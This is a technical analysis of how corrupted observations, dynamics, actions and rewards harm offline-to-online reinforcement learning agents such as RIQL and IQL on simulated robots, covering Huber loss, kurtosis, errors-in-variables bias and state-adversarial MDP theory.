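We can extend the example over several rounds of learning. A safe action counts as 1 and a fatal one as 0, β is 3, and in each round the agent learns only from the records its current policy has just collected. It starts with a 10% error rate. The table shows how often it takes the wrong action when all its records are correct, when 10% have the wrong state, and when 10% have the wrong outcome, with successes recorded as failures and failures as successes.

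| | All records true | 10% with the wrong state | 10% with the wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After one round | 0.6% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| After two rounds | 0.03% | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| Eventually | Near 0 | 5.7% | Near 0 |

When the outcomes are false, B's action looks successful in 10% of the records that show the agent taking it in A, no matter how rarely the agent takes it there. Its estimated value therefore stays low, and the agent stops taking it.

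With false states, the proportion depends on the agent's behaviour. At an error rate of 10%, half of the records that show B's action in A are really successes from B, and at 1%, more than 90% are. The less often the agent makes the mistake, the safer the mistake looks in the data, so the agent never unlearns it completely. At an error rate of 5.7%, the agent survives 20 steps about 31% of the time, which is better than 12% but still unsafe.

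These numbers depend on the example's assumptions, and He and colleagues did not measure how many misfiled successes their buffers contained. The example shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it caused their results.

The results across robots are at least consistent with this explanation. A Hopper or Walker2d episode ends when the robot falls, while a HalfCheetah episode always runs to its full length, so a single wrong action does less harm there. Under observation corruption, RIQL's score fell online on Hopper and Walker2d but not on HalfCheetah. However, HalfCheetah also had the lowest starting score, so it had less room to fall.

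Results from policy expansion, a method introduced in *Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), provide stronger evidence that the corruption affects the choice of actions. On Hopper under observation corruption, RIQL-PEX ended at 45.9, even though it always had access to the old policy, which had scored 78.3. He and colleagues froze the old policy, so the false records cannot have damaged it.

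Most likely, the agent too often preferred worse actions from the new policy. It chose actions by comparing estimated Q-values, so the corruption probably affected its choices by causing errors in those estimates. Switching between two policies could also have disrupted the robot's movements, but the same method improved the score on Hopper under dynamics corruption.

Another clue is that He and colleagues used a different imitation rule for observation corruption, one proposed in *AlignIQL* (He, Shen and Wang, 2024). The usual weight, exp(β(Q − V)), grows with an action's estimated advantage, Q − V. The AlignIQL weight, exp(−η(Q − V)²), is largest when the action's estimated value, Q, equals V and shrinks as Q moves away from V in either direction. With β and η both at 3, an action with an estimated advantage of +1 gets a weight of about 20 under the usual rule and 0.05 under AlignIQL.

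This rule helped only under observation corruption, so an unusually high estimated advantage may often indicate an error when the observed states are false. *CAWR* (Hu, 2025) also proposes a version of advantage-weighted imitation for corrupted data.

Corrupted historical data can also anchor online learning to a wrong model of the environment, as Zhang and Yang note in *TRACER*. Their method gives old data less weight where it disagrees with new data. On 18 small tasks, it had the highest average return of the 17 algorithms and variants they tested, but it beat the strongest alternative in only 6 of 15 combinations of task type and corruption.

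Comparing old data with new cannot reveal corruption that affects both in the same way, as in He and colleagues' experiments. Dropping the offline data during the online phase made little difference to RPEX there, which is unsurprising because half of the new records were corrupt too.

### Heavy-tailed policies

He and colleagues' own evidence about exploration concerns the shape of the policy. They argue that attacks make it heavy-tailed, so that the agent occasionally takes actions far from its usual ones. They measure this by kurtosis:

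Kurt[X] = average of ((X − μ) / σ)⁴,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The fourth power gives extreme values a great deal of influence. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, but the figures they report are for excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3 so that a normal distribution scores 0.

He and colleagues trained IQL and RIQL on Hopper data under each type of random attack, then calculated kurtosis from 5,000 samples. The kurtosis of IQL's policy was about 0.3 without an attack and much higher with one. RIQL's policy was more heavy-tailed than IQL's, even though Yang and colleagues designed RIQL to handle heavy-tailed Bellman targets. He and colleagues conclude that RIQL reduces the heavy tails in its value estimates but makes the tails of its policy heavier.

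A policy with these tails can look sound in offline tests, where the agent takes only its most probable action, and still explore badly, because during exploration the agent samples from the whole distribution. In the example with states A and B, the safe action outnumbers the fatal one by nine to one in the recorded data, so an agent that always takes the most common action makes no mistakes. An agent that samples in the same proportions has a 12% chance of surviving 20 steps.

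This explains how the problem could begin, but not how it affects the final policy. He and colleagues also tested the final policies using their preferred actions, and RIQL's score on Hopper still fell to 29.2. Even the actions that the agent considered best had become worse, possibly because it had learned from its own poor exploration.

A small grid maze experiment with IQL illustrates the problem. The state was the agent's position, the agent could move in eight directions, and the reward was the negative of its distance from the goal. One policy was trained on a clean offline dataset and another on a version with noise added to half of the states. Each policy then collected new trajectories.

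He and colleagues report in their slides that, without corruption, the policy had a kurtosis of −0.24 and a path length of 18.4. With corruption, the kurtosis rose to 30.05 and the path length rose by half to 27.6. When they also used inverse probability weighting to penalise improbable actions with low estimated values, the kurtosis returned to −0.14 and the path length to 20.4.

The maze experiment supports the claim that false records can lead indirectly to bad actions, because only the dataset was corrupted. He and colleagues did not test false next states in the maze, so the experiment does not show that false observations are worse. They also say that the path drawn for each policy is its most probable one. If the reported lengths refer to those paths, the corruption changed the agent's most probable moves as well as its rare ones, and a test of the most probable moves would have revealed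 the fault.

### Unwanted randomness and deliberate exploration

A heavy-tailed policy resembles one that explores on purpose, since both give some probability to actions that do not look best. According to He and colleagues, the two differ in whether designers control the randomness. Designers set the amount of deliberate exploration through the algorithm's parameters, but they do not choose the randomness that an attack adds and cannot directly adjust it.

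Deliberate exploration can be just as dangerous at any given moment. An agent that deliberately took the wrong action 10% of the time would also have a 12% chance of surviving 20 steps. But its designers could lower that rate as the agent learned, or restrict its experiments to situations where mistakes do little harm. If its records were accurate, the agent would also need only a few trials to learn that the action was fatal. Under continuing observation corruption, each trial is just as dangerous, but the agent learns less from it because misfiled successes offset the failures.

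Removing the randomness would not solve the problem, because the agent still needs to explore. He and colleagues tested deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state, on Hopper under action and dynamics corruption. These policies usually do better than random ones in offline training on corrupted data, but online they could do worse. He and colleagues suggest that adding a little noise to a fixed action is an inefficient way to explore.

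### Why heavy tails cannot explain the ordering

Heavy tails are probably not the main reason that agents struggle to recover from observation attacks. On Hopper, He and colleagues found more pronounced heavy tails under reward corruption than under observation corruption, yet agents did better under reward corruption during online training. RIQL's score fell by about 5 points under reward corruption, compared with 49 under observation corruption. RPEX gained 28 points under reward corruption and lost 5 under observation corruption.

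Their explanation of the tails is also incomplete. They argue that heavy-tailed Bellman targets make the policy heavy-tailed through weighted imitation. But Yang and colleagues found that reward corruption has little effect on the shape of the targets, so something else must produce the tails in that case. One candidate is the exponential in the imitation weights. At β = 3, overestimating an action's advantage by 2 multiplies its weight by about 400, so even moderate errors could give a few actions far too much influence.

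Heavy tails also occur without attacks. *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Q-Value Bias in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* reports that Q-value errors often become heavy-tailed when existing offline-to-online methods continue training online.

Kurtosis is a poor guide to harm because it can be highest when bad actions are rarest. If an agent chooses between two actions and picks the wrong one with probability p, the excess kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6. The table applies this formula to the earlier example, in which each error ends the episode.

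| Probability of the wrong action | Excess kurtosis | Chance of surviving 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 82% |
| 10% | 5.1 | 12% |
| 50% | −2 | 0.0001% |

The most dangerous policy here has the lowest kurtosis, and normal values also vary between tasks. On HalfCheetah, He and colleagues report in their slides a kurtosis of 3.65 for IQL without an attack and 7.99 for RIQL under reward corruption. Even the clean value is far above the 0.3 they found on Hopper. Using kurtosis to diagnose a training run therefore requires a clean run of the same task for comparison.

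IQL's official implementation draws each action from a normal distribution, so its actions in any single state have an excess kurtosis of 0. If such a policy has a high kurtosis across many samples, the cause must be differences between states, not a heavy tail within one of them.

### Noisy actions, neural networks and other complications

Corrupting the recorded actions also pairs true states with wrong actions. If these mismatches alone caused the damage, action attacks should be about as harmful as observation attacks, yet RPEX made one of its largest gains under action corruption. Plain RIQL sometimes did worse. On Walker2d, its score fell from 85.9 to 48.8 under action corruption, although the result varied widely between runs.

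The difference probably arises because random errors in actions, being as likely to be too high as too low, tend to cancel out and leave the average recorded action in a state about right. Errors in the recorded state do not cancel in the same way, because they mix together actions that belong to different states. The policy then responds too weakly to changes in state. In the simplest case, with one state variable and a linear relationship between state and action, noise of the size that He and colleagues used would weaken the response by about 14% if it affected half of the records. That could be serious for a robot that must constantly correct its balance.

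The results on training intensity are consistent with this. More updates per unit of new data helped mainly under action corruption, though they slightly reduced performance overall. Extra training can average out random errors in the actions, but when observations are corrupted, it cannot recover the true state in which each action was taken.

The robots' actions are also continuous, not choices between two options. In Yang and colleagues' main experiments, IQL and RIQL learn the weighted average of the recorded actions, not the most common one. Suppose the safe action is +1 in A and −1 in B, and 10% of the actions are recorded under the wrong state. With equal weights, the policy learns to output 0.8 in A every time. The occasional large error in the records becomes a small error in every action, so testing only the policy's preferred action would still reveal the fault.

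Neural networks generalise between similar states, so an action recorded under the wrong state can have little effect if many correct records surround it, or its effect can spread to states that the attack never touched. Random noise may also produce combinations of positions and speeds that the robot never reaches. An action recorded under such a state does harm only if the network generalises from it to states that the robot does reach.

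The claim that dynamics attacks introduce no new actions applies only to agents that imitate. An agent that searches all possible actions for the highest Q-value can choose an OOD action because that action's estimated value is wrong, and false next states cause such errors. Yang and colleagues replaced IQL's imitation step with direct maximisation of Q and kept its value learning unchanged. Under mixed corruption, with a 10% rate for each of the four entries in a record, scores on Hopper and Walker2d fell almost to zero, well below behaviour cloning. In their main experiment, EDAC, an algorithm that maximises a deliberately cautious estimate of Q, had an average score of about 1 under both observation and dynamics corruption.

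Policy expansion lies between imitation and full maximisation. It uses Q only to choose between the actions its two policies propose, so a dynamics attack can cause a wrong choice between them but cannot make the agent search through every possible action.

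## How each attack distorts value learning

Weighted imitation and policy expansion both rely on estimated values, so errors in Q and V can change an agent's behaviour even when it sees its true state. A dynamics attack corrupts the agent's training targets by giving it false next states, but a suitable loss function can remove much of that error. Observation attacks are harder to undo because they pair correct targets with the wrong states.

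### Learning Q as a regression problem

IQL updates Q by regression, which uses examples to learn how to predict a target from an input. Each transition record is one example, with (s, a) as the input and r + γV(s') as the target.

A stored dynamics attack changes only the target, so the network receives the correct state with the wrong value. With a stored observation attack, the target is still a fair estimate of the action's value in the true state, but the network receives a different state as input.

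Random errors in the targets and in recorded actions tend to average out over many records, but errors in the inputs do not.

### Why false next states produce extreme targets

Yang and colleagues trained IQL on Hopper for three million steps, then examined 2,048 Bellman targets. Dynamics corruption had made the distribution of targets heavy-tailed. It also raised the kurtosis of the targets on Walker2d, and heavier tails generally went with lower scores.

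The noise itself has no heavy tails, since it shifts each coordinate by at most one standard deviation. The heavy tails in the target errors may arise partly because the noise affects only some records. If 30% of the targets have normally distributed errors and the rest have none, the errors across all targets have a kurtosis of 3/0.3 = 10, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

Extrapolation probably contributes too. V learns from the s entries, which remain correct under a dynamics attack, but the target evaluates V at the false s'. The robot never reaches some of these false states, so no training data constrain V there. IQL's safeguard against untried actions does not protect against impossible next states.

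Squared error works badly with extreme targets. Suppose ten records describe the same action in the same state, nine with a target of 50 and one with a false target of 500. The estimate that minimises squared error is the mean, so the false record nearly doubles the estimate, from 50 to 95.

RIQL replaces squared error with the Huber loss. If x is the difference between the target and Q(s, a), the loss is

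x² / (2δ) when |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 when |x| > δ.

A record's influence on the estimate grows with its error up to the threshold δ, as under squared error, and stays constant beyond it. With δ = 1, the estimate in the example settles at about 50.1 because the false target has no more influence than a target of 52 would.

The same protection causes an error if the 500 is genuine. An action that usually leads to 50 and occasionally to 500 is worth 95 on average, but the Huber loss would still put it near 50. Sun, Zhou and Fan (2017), in *Adaptive Huber Regression*, show that a fixed threshold generally gives a biased estimate of the mean when the errors are asymmetric. They raise the threshold as the number of examples grows, which reduces the bias while keeping some protection against extremes.

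In the formula above, a small δ brings the loss close to absolute error. Yang and colleagues, however, describe δ = 0.1 as the setting closest to ordinary squared error, so anyone reusing RIQL's settings should check how the code defines δ.

### What Lemma 5 guarantees

Yang and colleagues support the Huber loss with a result they call Lemma 5. It assumes that each target equals the correct expected target plus an error ε. The error must average zero, and the average of |ε|^(1+ν) must be finite for some ν > 0. This allows for tails so heavy that the variance is infinite. The largest error in the estimated Q then shrinks at least as fast as

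N^(−min{ν/(1+ν), 1/2}),

up to a constant, where N is the number of records. If the variance is finite, 100 times as much data reduces this bound tenfold. With ν = 0.5, it reduces the bound by a factor of about 4.6.

As printed, the lemma requires the error to average zero for each combination of s, a and s'. That is too strict, because fixing the recorded next state also fixes the dynamics error, which can then average zero only if it is zero. The proof uses a theorem by Sun and colleagues that requires a zero average only for each input, which here is (s, a).

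Even this weaker condition can fail under a dynamics attack. Symmetric noise in s' gives symmetric errors in V(s') only where V changes at a steady rate. Suppose a robot's value is highest when it stands upright and falls by 6x² when it leans by x standard deviations. Any error in the recorded lean of an upright robot then makes its position look worse. Noise at the main experimental scale lowers the value by 2 on average in the corrupt records, or by 1 across all records if half are corrupt. The Huber loss may still do well here if most records of the same action are clean and agree with each other, but Lemma 5 wouldn't explain that result.

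The proof also gives every state-action pair its own value, as in a table, and Sun and colleagues' theorem requires far more examples than there are values to estimate. A simulated robot has continuous states and actions, so almost every pair in its data occurs only once. RIQL also keeps δ fixed during training, whereas in the theorem δ depends on the amount of data. The lemma therefore explains why a Huber loss is sensible, but it does not guarantee that RIQL's neural networks learn the right values.

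### Taking the lower of two estimates

The standard implementation of IQL trains two Q-functions and uses the lower estimate to update V and the policy. This technique, clipped double Q-learning, usually helps with corrupt data. The two functions tend to disagree more about corrupt records, so taking the minimum lowers their estimated value and reduces their influence on the policy. When Yang and colleagues trained IQL with a single Q-function, it did notably worse under most kinds of corruption but better under dynamics corruption.

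They found that under dynamics corruption, taking the minimum of two value estimates kept pushing the estimates down until they diverged below zero. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. If two estimates have independent, zero-mean, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the lower one is on average 0.56σ below the true value. V learns this lower value, which is then used in the next targets, and taking the minimum again subtracts another 0.56σ on average.

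If σ stays constant, discounting limits the total shortfall to about 56σ at γ = 0.99. But the two functions may disagree more as their values grow in magnitude. Suppose σ is always a fraction k of the value's magnitude. If we ignore rewards, each round multiplies a negative value by γ(1 + 0.56k). When k is above about 1.8%, this factor exceeds 1 and the values fall without limit. Heavy-tailed targets make such disagreement likely, since two networks rarely fit the same extreme values identically. The calculation leaves out IQL's expectile, which pushes V up and would offset part of the fall.

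RIQL trains K Q-functions with the Huber loss and takes the α-quantile of their estimates. This is the minimum of two estimates when K = 2 and α = 0, the second-lowest of five when K = 5 and α = 0.25, and the median when α = 0.5. The table shows how far each setting lowers the estimate on average if the errors are independent and normal. It also shows where RIQL used each setting in the main experiments with random corruption.

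| Setting | Average shift | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Lower of two | −0.56σ | Standard IQL |
| K = 3, α = 0.25 | −0.42σ | Walker2d, dynamics; Hopper, observation |
| K = 5, α = 0.25 | −0.50σ | HalfCheetah, dynamics; Walker2d, observation |
| K = 5, α = 0.1 | −0.90σ | HalfCheetah, observation |
| K = 5, α = 0.5 | 0 | Hopper, dynamics |

On Hopper, choosing the median removes the downward shift. On HalfCheetah, the shift of 0.50σ is nearly as large as the 0.56σ from taking the minimum of two Q-functions, so the quantile alone is unlikely to have stabilised the values there. The Huber loss probably helped by keeping extreme targets from driving the Q-functions apart, which reduces σ.

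### False observations and the shrinking slope

Statisticians have long studied regression with faulty inputs, under the name "errors in variables". *Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on measurement error in epidemiology, gives the standard result for one input. Suppose an outcome depends on X in a straight line, but the data contain X plus random error. If the error is independent of X and averages zero, the fitted slope is

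true slope × variance of X / (variance of X + variance of the error).

The fraction is called the reliability ratio. It is below 1 whenever there is any error, so the fitted line is too flat.

In He and colleagues' main settings, the uniform noise has a variance of 1/3 in the corrupt records. Half of the new records are corrupt, so the noise variance averages 1/6 over all new records. For a state variable with a variance of 1, the fitted slope is 1/(1 + 1/6), or about 0.86, times the true slope.

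More data does not correct the slope, which settles at 0.86 with either 10,000 records or 10 million. If noise of the same variance were in the target instead, the slope would be correct on average and typically off by only about 0.004 with 10,000 records.

The flatter line would give the best straight-line prediction from each reading if an agent's future observations were just as noisy as its records, because an extreme reading is often partly an error. But the agents studied by He and colleagues act on true states, so the line is too flat for them.

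With several inputs, errors may do more than flatten the response. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, which covers studies of diet and disease, notes that when other variables are also measured imprecisely, the estimated effect of the main one can be wrong in either direction. Q has at least two inputs, the state and the action, which are usually related because the agent chose its actions based on the state.

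For example, suppose that the value depends only on the state, with a slope of 1. The state and action have a correlation of 0.8, so the agent mostly takes large actions in good states. With the same noise as before in the recorded state, a linear fit gives the state a slope of 0.68 and the action a slope of 0.25, although the action's true slope is 0. Because the recorded state is noisy, the action provides extra information about the true state, and the fit attributes part of the state's value to the action.

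This matters more for the policy than a general flattening would, because weighted imitation depends on differences between the values of actions in the same state. The agent would learn to prefer large actions everywhere, for no good reason. Noise in the targets would leave both slopes correct on average. The example may help explain why false observations do so little harm to behaviour cloning, which ignores values.

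### How misfiled records raise V

False observations also affect V directly. Suppose state A is worth 10, state B is worth 50, and each has its own usual action. If 10% of the records labeled as each state come from the other, Q learns that B's action is worth 50 in A, because every record labeled A with that action came from B.

V then combines the values of all the actions recorded in each state. An ordinary average would put V(A) at 14 and V(B) at 46. But IQL uses an expectile, which gives more weight to the better actions, and at τ = 0.7 the results are 18.2 and 48.2. This overvalues A, the poor state, by 8.2 and undervalues B, the good state, by only 1.8. The expectile lets IQL find the best actions in its data, but it also gives extra weight to successes recorded under the wrong state.

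The inflated V(A) raises the target of every record that ends in A, so actions that lead to a poor state start to look better. This happens even though all the rewards and next states in the data are true.

### Why the Huber loss helps less with misplaced inputs

The Huber loss limits the influence of a record whose target is far from the current estimate, but a misfiled record's target may not be far from it. In the example, every record of B's action in A gives a value of 50, so there are no outliers.

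RIQL also uses the Huber loss only for Q. A false next state directly enters only the Q loss, but a false observation also enters the losses for V and the policy, which lack the Huber loss's protection.

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, cite classical results showing that even one example with both a corrupt input and a corrupt target can throw off Huber regression by any amount. In a linear model, an example's pull on the slope is its error multiplied by its input. The Huber loss caps the error but not the input, so an example with a very large input can still dominate. They propose filtering out examples with outlying inputs before applying the Huber loss, and prove that this works even when an attacker has corrupted both inputs and targets.

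In the robot experiments, the noise in each coordinate has a strict limit, so the attack does not quite reach that worst case. A screening step might catch states that combine impossible postures and speeds, but it would miss a false state that looks ordinary.

A robust loss can sometimes correct for misplaced inputs. In the one-variable example, half of the records are clean. If these lie exactly on a straight line, minimising the absolute error recovers the true slope of 1 instead of 0.86, because the other records scatter around that line. The advantage shrinks if the targets contain other noise, and it disappears where false records outnumber true ones, as they do for B's action in A.

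When Yang and colleagues removed RIQL's components one at a time on Hopper and Walker2d, they found that the Huber loss helped more under reward and dynamics corruption, while the quantile estimator helped more under observation and action corruption. The quantile estimator needs the Q-functions to disagree about a record's target, but the target doesn't have to be extreme.

This difference probably explains much of why RIQL reduced the harm from dynamics attacks far more than the harm from observation attacks.

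### How errors build up through bootstrapping

Bootstrapping, which means learning from targets that contain earlier estimates, lets errors build up. If corruption adds the same error b to every target, the values end up wrong by b/(1 − γ), or 100b at γ = 0.99. Curvature in V can cause target errors under a dynamics attack, though they would rarely be the same in every state.

Flattening of the value slope also compounds from one fit to the next. Suppose the reward at each step equals one state variable x, and x keeps a fraction φ of its value from one step to the next, plus fresh noise that keeps its variance at 1. The true value then has slope 1/(1 − γφ) in x. If an observation attack multiplies the slope by 6/7 at every fit, the next targets are computed from the flattened V, and the following fit flattens the slope again. The slope settles at (6/7)/(1 − (6/7)γφ).

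| Share of x that persists (φ) | True slope | Slope with false s | Average slope with false s' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 5.7 | 100 |

A modest error in one fit can therefore grow large when a state's effects last for many steps. In the last row, the agent behaves much as if its discount factor were 0.85 instead of 0.99, so a reward ten steps away counts about 19% as much as an immediate one, instead of 90%.

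False next states leave the average slope correct in this example, but they make individual targets very noisy. In the last row, the target errors have a standard deviation of about 40. Averaging out errors this large takes a lot of data, which fits He and colleagues' view that errors in the Bellman targets still limit RIQL's progress under dynamics attacks.

The table assumes a straight-line fit with squared error. A neural network can fit curves, and RIQL's loss may correct part of the flattening, so the numbers show the direction of the effect but not its size in the robot experiments. Comparing learned values with the returns that agents earn from true states would test for the effect in those experiments, but neither He and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report that comparison.

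### What Theorem 3 can and cannot explain

Yang and colleagues also prove a general result about IQL on corrupt data, Theorem 3. It limits how much worse a policy can be if IQL learns it from corrupt instead of clean data. With β = 1, the difference in value is at most

√(2M) · Rmax / (1 − γ)² · (√ε₁ + √ε₂) + 2Rmax / (1 − γ)² · √(Mζ/N).

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Rmax | The largest possible size of a reward |
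| γ | The discount factor |
| N | The number of records |
| M | A coverage limit: the policies that IQL tries to imitate may visit any state-action pair at most M times as often as it occurs in the corresponding data |
| ε₁, ε₂ | Imitation errors on clean and corrupt data: the average difference (KL divergence) between the policy IQL tries to imitate and the one it learns |
| ζ | Total corruption: the sum of 2ζᵢ + log ζ'ᵢ over all records |
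| ζᵢ | The largest error that corruption can cause in the expected target for record i's state and action, over all possible value functions within the allowed range |
| ζ'ᵢ | The largest factor by which any action is over- or under-represented in record i's state, compared with the policy that collected the clean data |

Yang and colleagues describe ζᵢ as measuring reward and dynamics corruption, and ζ'ᵢ as measuring observation and action corruption. Raising ζᵢ by 10 adds 20 to the total, while a tenfold distortion in how often actions appear adds only log 10, or about 2.3. Read this way, the theorem suggests that IQL should tolerate observation attacks well.

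He and colleagues cite the same theorem to explain why observation attacks are so difficult. They argue that out-of-distribution actions and large errors in the Bellman targets make the bound loose.

The two readings are compatible because a logarithm grows slowly but has no upper limit. log ζ'ᵢ is small if an observation attack only changes how often familiar actions appear in a state, but if the attack adds a new action to the state's records, as in the example with states A and B, the ratio and the bound are both infinite. In continuous state spaces, the ratio is normally infinite for missing actions even without an attack, because most states appear only once in the data, with a single action.

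An observation attack can add to ζᵢ as well as ζ'ᵢ, because ζᵢ compares the recorded outcome with what should have followed from the recorded state. If the recorded state is false, the true reward and next state will usually be wrong for it. The linear part of the formula can therefore include the effects of observation attacks as well as dynamics attacks.

For dynamics attacks, ζᵢ does not depend on how far the next state has moved, because it covers every possible value function, including ones that change abruptly between neighbouring states. If the true outcome of an action is certain, a tiny random shift in the recorded next state can therefore count as much as a huge one.

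Theorem 3 also leaves out most of the damage to value learning. Its proof assumes that IQL has already found the optimal value function and covers only the harm from imitating corrupt data using that function. Yang and colleagues justify the assumption for unlimited data with τ approaching 1, and rely on Lemma 5 for heavy-tailed targets. But their experiments use τ = 0.7. More importantly, Lemma 5 requires errors to average zero for each recorded state and action, and false observations generally break that condition. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the flattened slopes and inflated values described above.

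The bound is also too loose to rank the attacks in these experiments. With γ = 0.99, two policies can differ in value by at most 200 · Rmax, but the corruption term is 20,000 · Rmax · √(Mζ/N). Since M is at least 1, the bound can be informative only if the average corruption per record, ζ/N, is below 0.0001. A dynamics attack on 30% of the records raises the average far above that, and an observation attack can make ζ infinite.

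The argument by He and colleagues has a further gap, because a loss can be small even when its upper bound is large. If B's action happened to work just as well in A, the agent would lose nothing, but the bound would still be infinite.

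## What more learning can repair when the attack is live

A live attack interferes with the agent's interaction with its environment, not just with the stored records. If the attack changes the dynamics but the agent still sees states correctly, its new records accurately describe the world it now has to act in. If the attack falsifies observations, two states that need different actions can look the same, and more records of the same kind cannot help the agent tell them apart.

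In the earlier example, an agent faces two equally common states, A and B, each with one safe action that is fatal in the other. If a live dynamics attack swaps the two safe actions, the old policy fails every time. A few failures in each state are enough to correct it, as long as records from before the swap don't outweigh the new ones.

Now suppose the dynamics stay the same but the sensor reports the wrong state 10% of the time, at random. When the agent reads A, it is in A 90% of the time, and more training doesn't change this. The best it can do with a single reading is trust it, so it takes the fatal action 10% of the time and has a 12% chance of surviving 20 steps.

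Memory can help. If the agent could take three independent readings before each action and act on the majority, its error rate would fall to 2.8% and its chance of surviving 20 steps would rise to 57%. If an attacker falsified all three readings, the majority would be wrong too, and the agent would need a signal that the attacker cannot alter, such as a second sensor or the reward.

Some observation faults still let the agent identify the state. A sensor that always reads 50 metres too far gives each position its own reading, so an agent that keeps training can learn the right action for each new reading and recover completely.

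### The state-adversarial MDP

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), a formal model of live observation attacks. An SA-MDP is an ordinary MDP with a set B(s) added for each state s, containing the states that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is s. If GPS readings can be wrong by up to five metres, for example, B(s) contains every position within five metres of s.

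In the formal analysis, the attacker is a function ν that shows the agent the same false state ν(s), chosen from B(s), whenever the true state is s. The agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the reward and the next state depend on s.

Finding the strongest attack on a fixed policy means solving an ordinary MDP in which the attacker's action is the false observation and its reward is the agent's loss. Finding the best defence is much harder, as a small example by Zhang and colleagues shows.

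The example has three states in a loop, S1 → S2 → S3 → S1, and two actions, staying put and moving on. The agent earns 1 for moving on from S1 and 1 for staying in S2 or S3. Everything else earns 0. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 100. The attacker can show the agent any state in place of the true one.

| Policy | Value from S1 | Value from S2 | Value from S3 |
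|---|---|---|---|
| Move on from S1, stay in S2 and S3 (no attack) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, under attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on, under attack | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Choose at random, under attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first policy is perfect without an attack, but an attacker can make it worthless by causing the agent to take the wrong action in every state. The other three ignore the observation, so the attacker can't affect them.

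Theorem 4 in the same paper states that an SA-MDP does not always have an optimal memoryless policy, meaning one that reacts only to the current observation and does at least as well as every other such policy from every state. In the example, an optimal policy would have to match the value of 100 that always staying gives from S2 and S3, so the agent would have to stay whenever it observed either state. The policy would also have to match the value of 50 that random choice gives from S1, so the agent would sometimes have to move on when it observed S1. But then the attacker could show S1 while the agent was in S2 or S3, and the agent would sometimes leave, which would lower its value there below 100.

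The theorem does not rule out a good defence with memory. In this example, the agent could stay, and if that earns nothing, move on once and then stay for good. This rule is worth 100 from S2 and S3 and 99 from S1, whatever the attacker shows. It works because the attacker in an SA-MDP cannot change rewards, and here the reward reveals whether the agent is in S1. An agent that learns online already receives rewards, although in most tasks they reveal less about the state than here.

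### How much a memoryless policy can lose

Theorem 5 limits the damage to a given policy. If V(s) is its value without an attack and Ṽ(s) its value under the strongest attack, then

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)),

where ŝ is any state in B(s) and α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · Rmax. D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of actions. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

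A policy that acts almost the same way on nearby observations therefore loses little to the attacker. In the three-state example, choosing actions at random has a distance of 0 and loses nothing to the attacker, but it earns only half the reward that the agent could earn with true observations. Where neighbouring states need different actions, as they do just before and just after a junction, a smoother policy is safer under attack but worse at the task.

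The constant α in the bound is large, about 19,800 · Rmax when γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.005. The bound mainly serves to motivate a penalty that Zhang and colleagues add to several learning algorithms. The penalty applies to policies that respond very differently to similar observations.

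### Why changed dynamics are easier to plan for

In a robust MDP, by contrast, the agent sees the true state but is unsure of the transition probabilities, so it plans for the worst ones in a given set. In the most common version, the uncertainty is independent for each state and action, so the worst case for braking at a junction does not restrict the worst case for accelerating on a straight road.

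This independence permits a robust version of the Bellman equation, which He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, write for tasks with a fixed number of steps:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + min over P in U(s, a) of the average of V(s') under P,

V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a).

U(s, a) is the set of possible next-state distributions. Suppose braking leaves a car in a position worth 50 on a dry road and 20 on ice, and the chance of ice is between 10% and 30%. The worst-case average is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41. The agent works backwards from the last step to the first, calculating the worst-case average for each action and choosing the action with the highest.

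The method chooses the best action for each state separately, so the agent has to know which state it is in. In an SA-MDP, the agent has to respond to an observation the same way in every true state that the attacker can disguise as that observation. A response that helps in one of these states can do harm in another, so no memoryless policy is best in every state of the three-state example.

In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) compare how hard different attacks are to defend against, measured by computing time. They consider four things an attacker could change: the environment's true state, the agent's observation, the action on its way to the environment, and the reward on its way to the agent. They call a false observation a "perceived-state attack" when the agent would otherwise see the full state. Changes to the true state or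 the action alter what follows the agent's choice, so both are forms of live dynamics attack.

If perceived-state attacks are possible, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP. This is true even if the agent knows exactly how the attacker behaves, because it still has to solve a partially observable MDP, in which observations give only indirect evidence about the state. Solving those problems is already NP-hard.

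Without perceived-state attacks, the contest becomes a game in which the two sides take turns and both know the true state. McMahan and colleagues prove that an agent can then compute an optimal defence in polynomial time against attacks on the true state, actions and rewards, alone or combined. Their proof needs several conditions:

- The agent can see the full state.
- Rewards take a finite number of values, unless the attacker leaves rewards alone.
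- Either the attacker's only aim is to minimise the agent's reward, or the task has a fixed number of steps.

These results concern how hard it is to find a defence, not how much damage an attack does. McMahan and colleagues also tested attacks on a 10 × 10 grid with patches of lava, where the attacker could act only in two corner regions. The agent's best policy earned 3 without an attack, 0 when the attacker moved the agent, −100 with false observations and −160 with altered actions. The most damaging attack was therefore one of the attacks that has an efficient defence. The agent could still earn 3 by walking between the two corner regions.

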